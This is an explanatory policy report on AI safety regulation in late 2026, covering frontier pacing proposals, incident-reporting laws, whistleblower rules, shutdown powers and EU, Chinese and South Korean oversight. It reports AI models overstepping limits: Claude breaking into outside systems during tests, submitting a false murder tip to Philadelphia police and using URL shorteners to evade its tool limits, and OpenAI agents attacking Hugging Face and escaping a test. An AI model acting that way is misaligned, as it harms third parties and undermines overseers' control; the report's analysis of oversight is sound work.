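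In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day wait to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and favors a full stop instead. Lifland also favors pausing AI research as soon as possible and then negotiating an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

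The wait could still be useful practice for a binding rule, because Anthropic will find out whether it can separate capabilities research from other work, as such a rule would require. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who are meant to have access similar to an employee's, and they could check whether staff respect the wait.

### A shared limit, and how to measure it

A developer that slows down alone may lose ground to its rivals. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on November 30, therefore proposes common limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggest that developers show they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits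 on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman do not specify where that limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, which falls to 4 if the probability rises to one in four. Under this proposal, developers would agree not to train models below a certain perplexity until they had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own perplexity figures, even though they help competitors gauge the company's progress, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

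Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in return and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to basing a limit on perplexity because it covers only pretraining and misses what a model learns through reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes two further problems that Anthropic raised. A limit would give developers a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems, and they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

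Two OpenAI models illustrate the first objection. Lorica notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, from which perplexity is calculated, but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A limit on perplexity would have treated the two models the same.

Developers could also game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, write that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its perplexity would make it look weaker than it was. They still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing, though worse than other ways of slowing development.

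Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much a limit might achieve. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability still rose about half as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (plausible range 35% to 75%). If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov doesn't assume, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. That would slow development far more than a 14-day wait. But developers would then get more of their progress from reinforcement learning, the stage that Mills's sources blame for teaching models to cheat, so any agreed limit would need a second measure that covers reinforcement learning.

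### What employees fear

Mills drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released, and that these models are difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and other employees also told Mills they feared executives would put profit before safety.

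OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility starts in training, and that it may hold back even when doing so hurts the company. Neither company disputed, in the replies Mills quotes, that the strongest models are hard to control. Readers can't tell from anonymous interviews how many employees share these fears, but the sources know about models that no outsider has seen.

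SB 53 protects some of these employees if they report to the state attorney general or a federal authority. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It might not cover a researcher who works on making models more capable, even though that researcher may be the first to see what a new model can do.

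## Reporting incidents and shutting a model down

The public can learn from an employee's warning that a model has misbehaved, but more often the news comes from the developer. The developer has to notice the event, judge how serious it is, tell the people affected, and decide whether to correct the model or switch it off. The three state laws on frontier models govern only one part of this work. They list four kinds of event that a developer must report to the state, and they set deadlines.

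### Finding an incident

Developers find many incidents by searching transcripts, the records of what a model did during a task. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack in July 2026 prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems.

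That search missed a fourth case. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff came across its transcripts in August while collecting material for METR. The incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, happened in January and went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found no other case of similar severity, but this kind of review depends on a model reporting honestly on misbehavior by related models.

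All four incidents happened in hacking tests built by the same outside partner. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the tests connected to the real internet.

Sometimes an outsider notices an incident before the developer does. OpenAI says it learned of its agents' attack from Hugging Face. The UK AI Security Institute published its own report after Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests.

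The state laws require a large developer to describe in its framework how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, but they don't require it to monitor its models in any particular way.

### Judging how serious it is

Someone at the company then has to classify the event. The developer decides who does this and whether a worrying transcript goes to a team leader or the chief executive. Latham & Watkins suggests that developers write down their escalation procedures before the Illinois audits begin in 2028.

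Anthropic judged that Claude's actions in the four break-ins were misaligned but narrow. Claude kept to the exercises, in some cases tried to stop, and didn't work with other copies of itself or hide evidence. But when Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that Claude was not in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, even while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm. That result weakens the excuse that Claude believed it was only doing an exercise.

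The developer also decides what to do about an incident. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused some training after the break-ins, and that teams that had moved to other work had to meet security criteria before returning to their old roles. No authority ordered the pause or approved the criteria.

### What developers must report, and how fast

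All three state laws use the term "critical safety incident" for the events a developer must report, and they define four kinds.

| Kind of incident | Does someone have to be hurt? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft | Yes, the incident must result in death or injury |
| A catastrophic risk that comes true | There must be harm, but property damage of more than $1 billion is enough |
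| Loss of control over a model | Yes, it must cause death or injury |
| A model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls | No, but it must show a materially greater catastrophic risk |

The injury requirement excludes some alarming events. Suppose Alder discovers that a foreign intelligence agency has stolen the weights of its best model. Unless the theft has already led to a death or injury, Alder does not have to report it. If someone hurts people with the stolen copy months later, the theft becomes reportable, but Alder may never learn that its model was involved.

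Since January 2026, California has required these reports within 15 days. Starting January 1, 2027, New York and Illinois will require them within 72 hours. In all three states, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Ordinary reports go to the Office of Emergency Services in California, to the new oversight office in New York, and to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general in Illinois.

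Suppose an agent running hospital equipment escapes its developer's control and injures a patient, and the developer discovers this at noon on Monday, March 1, 2027. If other patients are still in imminent danger, the developer must alert an authority by noon on Tuesday. If the danger has passed, it must report to New York and Illinois by noon on Thursday and to California by March 16.

SB 53, as enacted, gives a developer 15 days to report an incident, counted from the day the developer discovers it, although a California State Assembly analysis describes the period as running from the incident itself. A developer that takes seven months to notice an incident therefore still has 15 days to report it. Although the law can penalize a company for hiding incidents it knows about, one that searches carelessly may never find any to report.

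An incident report in California can be short. The developer gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use, according to the text in CounselStack, a legal database. The public can also file reports, but will rarely know enough to do so.

The public may not see the reports either. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, it is unclear what consequences a report to the Office of Emergency Services will have. The office must report to the legislature every year on the incidents it has reviewed. Its first report is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

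None of the three laws requires a developer to notify the victim of an incident. A company whose model breaks into a hospital's computers may have to tell the state if someone is injured, but these laws let the company decide whether and when to tell the hospital.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved killings. Claude filled in a tip form for a real case. "I may have information regarding this case," it wrote, and said it recalled seeing someone matching the description in the area. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude left the name and contact fields blank.

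The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

Two days later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four types of behavior. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. It had also worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and used URL shortening services to get past limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic said it had notified each agency and briefed the White House, but it did not name the organizations, partly to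 avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

Nothing Anthropic disclosed had to be reported under SB 53, the only one of the three laws then in force. None of it involved stolen or altered weights, and the harm was far below 50 deaths or $1 billion. One could argue that Anthropic lost control of Claude when Claude sent the tip, since nobody at the company wanted a false statement to reach the police. But no one was injured, so the tip would not have to be reported even if a court accepted that argument.

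The rule on deception is harder to apply. It covers only deception aimed at the developer, and the tip could have deceived the police instead. Claude's use of URL shorteners is closer to what the rule covers. A shortened address hides its destination, and Claude used such addresses to get around a limit on its own tool, which a regulator might call a deceptive technique. For the rule to apply, the regulator would also have to find that the behavior showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. SB 53 also excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it.

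Anthropic said the cases it had identified had "minimal real-world impact". The statute uses a different test, and an act that does no damage can still reveal a dangerous tendency. But getting around a limit on web addresses seems far from catastrophic, and SB 53 probably did not require a report on any of the four types of behavior.

Three facts could change or complicate that answer:

- Anthropic has not disclosed whether Haiku 4.5 is above the law's computing threshold. If it isn't, the law did not apply to the tip at all.
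- Anthropic gave less detail than usual about each case, so outsiders can't rule out that one of them was more serious.
- Anthropic may have reported to California anyway, and the public would not necessarily know.

The Philadelphia police criticized Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The full delay was closer to three months. The department said that unsolved cases involve grieving families and that companies must prevent their systems from submitting false information to law enforcement.

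Anthropic considers these behaviors much less severe than the earlier break-ins. It attributes most of them to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. It is changing its training to make this less likely, and it has restricted some kinds of internet access during testing.

Persistence explains the URL shorteners well, but not the tip, because Claude met no obstacle on the police site. It appears to have treated a real form as practice material. The damage was small partly because the tip happened to end up as spam. If it had reached a detective, the police might have spent days looking for a person Claude had made up. An early warning would have taken Anthropic little effort and let the police check whether this was happening.

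Much of what the public knows about such incidents comes from voluntary disclosures. Anthropic published reports in July, September and October 2026, and OpenAI disclosed six cases of "unexpected or concerning" behavior in September. Both companies told the public more than SB 53 appears to require, but they chose which incidents to describe and when.

### Why California asked for a wider definition

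On September 18, three weeks before Anthropic's October report, Governor Newsom signed California's *Executive Order N-9-26*. The order sped up the state's new auditing laws and asked the Government Operations Agency to recommend, by November 16, possible amendments to California's AI safety laws. One possible amendment would extend the definition of critical safety incidents to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported.

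Newsom's reasons included apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI, and agents that had been "working, in some instances undetected for months, to hack other companies". He added that federal action was not forthcoming.

The request suggests that Newsom's office saw a gap in the law he had signed a year earlier. OpenAI's agents attacked a real company and Claude broke into other companies' systems, but there is no public report of death or injury. That leaves SB 53's rule on deception as the main ground for requiring a report. The rule may well not apply to Claude's break-ins, since Anthropic says the model never tried to conceal evidence.

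Companies in other industries report failures before anyone is hurt. American aircraft operators, for example, must immediately notify federal investigators of events such as an in-flight fire or a flight control malfunction, even if everyone lands safely. These reports are meant to help investigators find the fault before it kills someone. Early reporting seems at least as well suited to loss of control over an AI model, because the same model may be running in thousands of places.

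It is hard to decide which failures should be reported. A rule covering every time an agent exceeds its instructions would send the Office of Emergency Services too many trivial reports. One workable test would be whether a model gained unauthorized access to somebody else's system. That would cover the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's four break-ins, and probably the commands Claude ran on a server. It would not cover the Philadelphia tip, because anyone may use the tip form. The state would need a separate rule if it also wanted reports of false statements to public authorities.

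The order did not change the definition. The legislature would have to do that, and until it does, developers may still choose not to report such incidents to the state.

### When an employee disagrees with the developer

A developer can classify an incident as minor and tell nobody, but whistleblower laws let its staff report it anyway. SB 53 protects safety staff who warn about catastrophic risk, and also those who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of SB 53 itself. An engineer on a safety team who thinks the company has wrongly labeled an injury a software error to avoid filing a report can therefore go to the attorney general.

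From 2027, Illinois will protect staff in the same kinds of job when they tell the state's emergency management agency or another authority about a violation or a serious danger. Large developers there must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who used it. New York's act has no equivalent protection.

These rules would have been little help in the Philadelphia case. If an Anthropic employee had gone to the attorney general in August because the company had not yet told the police, SB 53 would probably not have protected them. The delay apparently broke no rule in the statute, and one false tip would not have put 50 lives at risk. California's general whistleblower law covers employees in any job, but only if they reasonably believe someone has broken a law.

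Critics say the legislature made the protection too narrow. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments made fewer people eligible and weakened the safeguards. LawAI objects to the high threshold of harm and notes that outside evaluators get no protection from retaliation. The lack of protection for evaluators seems particularly hard to defend, because evaluators such as METR see material that few other outsiders can. Anthropic found the January break-in only because it was preparing transcripts for METR. An evaluator that goes to the authorities risks losing access to the next model.

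The risk of leaks is a weak reason to deny the protection to a researcher who trains a model or an evaluator who tests it. Staff with access to a model's weights or to details of its weaknesses could do harm by disclosing them carelessly, but SB 53 protects reports to authorities, who can keep secrets.

### Who can switch a model off

A developer rarely needs to shut a model down completely. It can instead close one user's account, remove a tool, restore an earlier version or stop a single task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that stops tasks automatically during the company's tests. The classifier checks whether a model is aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape, or unexpectedly getting internet access. If it detects any of these, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

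No statute gives American officials a power designed to shut down a dangerous AI model, though a California proposal to create an emergency shutdown power is pending. The three state laws let an attorney general seek fines but not a shutdown. Under older laws, a judge could order a company to stop a practice, as California and the four nonprofits are asking courts to do, but such cases are slow.

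The Commerce Department came closest to ordering a shutdown with its June export order. The order applied only to foreign nationals, but it led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, according to *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI* (Siddiqui, 2026). The government can therefore force a shutdown in practice if a developer has no other way to obey an order, but that depends on how the company's systems are designed, not on whether the model has been found unsafe.

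The episode also showed that a developer can switch off a commercial model quickly. Anthropic announced on the day of the order that it would "abruptly disable" both models, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). This was an easy case because the company knew which models to disable and controlled the machines they ran on.

An agent that misbehaves inside the company is harder to stop, because someone has to notice it first. OpenAI could not halt an attack it did not know about. Anthropic reports it found no case of a model breaking through the company's sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find configuration errors that models had used, though none led to an outside system being compromised. These are Anthropic's own findings, and employees at both companies have said the strongest internal models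 are difficult to control.

Newsom's September order also asked for advice on requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with an independent verification organization continually checking that it works. SB 1047, which he vetoed in 2024, contained a similar requirement. Checking the switch matters as much as having one. Disabling a lightly used chatbot proves little, so a useful test would have staff find and stop hundreds of agents already at work, some of them on other companies' machines.

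## What the European Union, China and South Korea decide for developers

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has had the power to make a developer withdraw an AI model from the European market. American officials have no comparable power designed for AI. China makes companies pass a test before they open a chatbot to the public, and South Korea requires the developers of very large models to manage their risks and report to a ministry.

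### Which models the EU covers

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under the legal definition in Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, this risk must come from the models' high-impact capabilities and must significantly affect the EU market. That effect must come through the models' wide reach or through foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

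In practice, most cases depend on how much computing was used in training. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. That threshold is a tenth of the one in the US state laws, and the EU has no revenue test. Cedar, the invented company whose largest model took 5 × 10^25 operations, has no duties under the state laws, but the EU's full set of duties applies if it offers that model in Europe.

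A developer can contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities do not create a systemic risk (DLA Piper, 2025). The Commission can also designate a smaller model that is equally capable or influential, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. This power partly answers Governor Newsom's objection to SB 1047, that a threshold based on size and cost could miss a dangerous smaller model.

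According to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition or the developer learns that it will. Developers plan how much computing power they will use, so the Commission may hear of a model before its training ends.

The act exempts open-source developers from some paperwork, such as technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* states that developers of open-source models with systemic risk still have the additional duties, including notification and safety and security measures.

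### What the developers of these models must do

Article 55 of the act sets four duties:

- Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including red-teaming, and document the results.
- Assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that stem from the model's development, in the wording reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*.
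- Keep track of serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay, with possible corrective measures.
- Protect the model and the machines it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

These duties began on August 2, 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into line.

The US state laws mostly require developers to describe what they do, while the EU's AI Act requires them to do certain things. The state laws let a developer protect its model weights with only a password if it discloses this, but doing so would almost certainly violate the AI Act's requirement for adequate cybersecurity. However, the act doesn't define "adequate" or set a maximum allowed probability of a disaster. Most of the detail is in a separate document that developers can choose whether to sign.

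### How the Code of Practice hands part of the decision back

The Commission appointed independent experts to write a code that would turn these general duties into procedures. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, wrote the chapter on safety and security. A developer that signs it agrees to work roughly as follows:

1. It writes a safety framework, gives it to the AI Office and reassesses it at least every 12 months.
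2. It looks for systemic risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
3. It defines measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, decides which level of risk is acceptable, and justifies both choices.
4. It tests the model and compares the results with those tiers, leaving a safety margin. Outside evaluators must usually take part, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.
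5. It goes ahead only if it finds all the systemic risks acceptable, and BCLP, a law firm, notes that it must send the AI Office a report on the model before placing it on the market.

In the third step, developers make the central decision themselves: how much risk is acceptable, as CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes. METR has published a template framework with a sample "unacceptable" tier for models that can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on their own, but the Code does not prescribe this wording, and developers may change it.

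Suppose Alder, the invented large developer, signs the Code and decides that a model would be unacceptable only if it could make and release a biological weapon without human help. Alder would have to explain to the AI Office why a model that guides a novice through most of the work is safe enough to sell. The AI Office can reject the explanation and demand safeguards, so the arrangement is an outside check, but its officials also have no agreed number to compare Alder's threshold with.

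CSET considers it critical that developers fix their criteria in advance, so that they cannot adjust their risk tolerance just before a release. A signatory can still update its framework, which weakens this protection, but it must give the AI Office the new version within five business days. California allows 30 days to publish a change.

The Code is also more specific than the act about reporting incidents. A signatory has two days to send a first report if its model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. Cybersecurity breaches include theft of the model's weights, which developers must report to the US states only if somebody is hurt.

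### Who signed, and what the others must show

The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The large Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, were not on the list.

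Meta still has to carry out the four duties. *Article 55, EU AI Act* requires developers outside the Code to "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that these developers compare their measures with the Code and explain the differences, and warns that they may receive more requests for information. Meta would therefore have to defend its framework's lenient test (whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe) without an approved procedure to cite.

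### What the Commission can order

The Commission got its enforcement powers a year after the duties began, and until then it depended on developers' goodwill. In March 2026 an official said that larger developers had been hesitant to share information, even a summary of training data that the act required (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out the powers that have applied since August 2, 2026:

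| Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, or have experts do so, and demand access to it |
| 93 | Order a developer to comply or reduce risks; restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A company with $20 billion in revenue could therefore face a fine of up to $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. The Commission can also fine a developer for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. It will normally hold talks with the developer before issuing an order under Article 93. The developer can offer commitments, which the Commission then makes binding. A regulation in force since August 10 covers how developers must give access and how the Commission selects outside experts, according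 to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The Commission can evaluate a model before release, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). But a developer doesn't have to wait for its approval, and a signatory can launch a model the day after sending in its report. The developer therefore still decides on release unless officials act quickly.

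EU regulators may struggle to enforce these rules. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and Pisonero Hernández reports that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The signatories of an open letter summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) complain that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results itself. A recall applies only in the EU, and it can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

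The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus, but left these rules largely unchanged. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the package postponed the rules for certain high-risk uses of AI until December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products until August 2028. Enforcement against the developers of general-purpose models began on schedule, and the Commission's text of Article 51, current to July 27, 2026, shows no change to the threshold.

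### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 and asked developers of models with systemic risk extra questions, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received a request. Cornelißen notes that most of them were not already in informal contact with the office.

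Incident reporting under the AI Act has started poorly. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about agents that used an Austrian wiki as a message board, but would not say when the report arrived. OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known for weeks before the company publicly confirmed the episode. The company filed no report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission has acknowledged that the Act required one. The Commission could not yet fine OpenAI for this in May.

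On September 11, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. By then, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

In October the AI Office began looking into the attacks on Hugging Face and Claude's break-ins at three organizations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents, but that the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. By late November, Uuk writes, the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

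Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission would say only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Such requests are the mildest of its powers and the only one it has publicly used against a frontier developer so far.

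### Whether the AI Act covers internal use

All these incidents happened during testing, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies at that stage. The Commission told Soares that the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Article 55 gives this view some support because it mentions risks that stem from development. The act exempts models that a company uses purely internally, but the European Commission (2024) explained in a Q&A that this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

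However, the AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market or into service. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the act is product legislation, built around the moment a product reaches the market. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, which is a poor description of an agent accidentally escaping and hacking a real company.

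The Commission's argument is strongest for a model that the developer later sells in Europe. Officials can then argue that the model's risk assessment should have covered the dangers of testing it, and people familiar with the Commission's plans gave Bloomberg a similar argument. The Commission's position is much weaker if Alder trains a model in California, uses it only there and never offers it to anyone in Europe. There would be nothing to withdraw from the EU market, and it is doubtful that the act would apply. If companies start keeping their strongest models for themselves, as staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed, this second situation will become the more important one.

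Companies that signed the Code have promised more than the act clearly requires, because their promise to proceed only when risks are acceptable also covers development and use. Their employees can report violations to the AI Office through a confidential channel, described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Unlike SB 53's whistleblower protections, the channel is not limited to safety staff.

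### China's test before a chatbot opens

China decides in advance which chatbots the public may use. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilize people, which in practice includes ordinary chatbots, the company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities.

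The company tests its own model or hires someone to test it. It then sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, along with its test questions, list of blocked keywords and rules for labeling training data. Officials test the model themselves, and the national office makes the final decision. This is legally a filing, but it works like a license because the company can't launch the service until the regulator accepts it. The regulator had accepted 346 services by the end of March 2025.

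A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has set out the tests since November 2025. It is formally a recommendation, but a company that ignored it would have trouble getting its filing accepted.

| What the test covers | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of generated content | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
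| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 questions | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The third test stops a company from passing the second with a model that refuses to discuss anything sensitive. In a sample of 300, the model may answer at most 15 forbidden questions and refuse at most 15 permitted ones. Anthropic chose its own balance between these two kinds of error when it tuned Fable 5's filters.

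The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting subversion of state power or damaging the country's image, and nine concern discrimination. The rest cover matters such as trade secrets, privacy and inaccurate answers in specialized fields. The question bank for the first test must contain at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks, and at least 20 on each of the others. Company staff must also inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data and find at least 96% of them acceptable.

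None of the 31 categories is devoted to biological weapons, hacking ability or loss of control, so a model that is good at hacking can still pass the test. Instructions for making a nerve agent might fail as violent or terrorist content, but the test does not measure whether the model could guide someone through making one.

China has relied mostly on guidance to address catastrophic risk. A technical document from 2024, on which the standard is based, told companies to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make weapons, but it included no test for these. The government-backed AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, discusses loss of control and the misuse of nuclear, biological and chemical knowledge, but it is not binding. Seventeen Chinese companies made voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. The draft export controls of October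 2026 would restrict some powerful models, but only when a company sends them abroad.

The filing rules also don't apply to models that a company uses only internally, and publishing weights does not in itself count as a service to the public. China therefore leaves developers to make several of the decisions that worry safety researchers most. But it could change this faster than the United States could, because its regulator already examines models before they open to the public and could add questions about pathogens or cyberattacks by revising a standard, without a new law.

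### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Its safety duties apply to AI systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the US state laws. Under the government's implementing decree, the duties apply only if the system also uses the most advanced technology and could seriously and widely affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights.

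The developer of such a system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. It must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results of both to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Foreign companies above certain sizes, such as those averaging a million daily users in South Korea, need a local representative to deal with the ministry. The act does not set an acceptable level of risk or require approval before release.

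The ministry can investigate violations and order a company to stop or correct them. The highest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and it applies to ignoring such an order, not to the original failure to manage risk. The government also announced a grace period of at least a year in which it would generally not impose fines. A $20,000 fine is trivial for a large developer. The order matters more, because openly defying a government can damage a company's reputation and lose it contracts worth far more.

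### The three systems compared

The table uses the four levels of public control, from free choice to public decision. It applies to a model large enough to meet the EU and South Korean thresholds.

| Decision | European Union | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much catastrophic risk to accept | Outside check | Free choice | Disclosure duty |
| What to test | Outside check | Public decision for content, otherwise free choice | Disclosure duty |
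| Whether to open a service to the public | Developer decides, but the Commission can intervene | Public decision | Free choice |
| Whether to publish the weights | Developer decides, but the Commission can intervene | Free choice at home, export rules pending | Free choice |
| How to use a model internally | Disputed | Free choice | Unclear |
| Whether to withdraw a model | Public decision if the Commission acts | Public decision if the regulator acts | Public decision if the ministry finds a violation |

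Of the three, China has the firmest control over whether a chatbot can launch, and it uses that control mainly to restrict what the chatbot says. A regulator can check this by asking a few thousand questions and setting a pass mark. The EU has taken on the harder problem of catastrophic risk, which has no agreed pass mark, and it lets developers propose their own. How much this limits developers depends on how often the AI Office rejects their proposals. By early December 2026, it had not publicly rejected any.

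## Pending US proposals to move decisions to government

None of the proposals described here was law as of December 4, 2026. Several are only drafts or recommendations, and their sponsors may still change them.

California Governor Newsom published a set of recommendations, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on November 18. They would give the state several decisions that SB 53 leaves to developers, but the legislature still has to turn them into bills. Newsom leaves office in January. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation.

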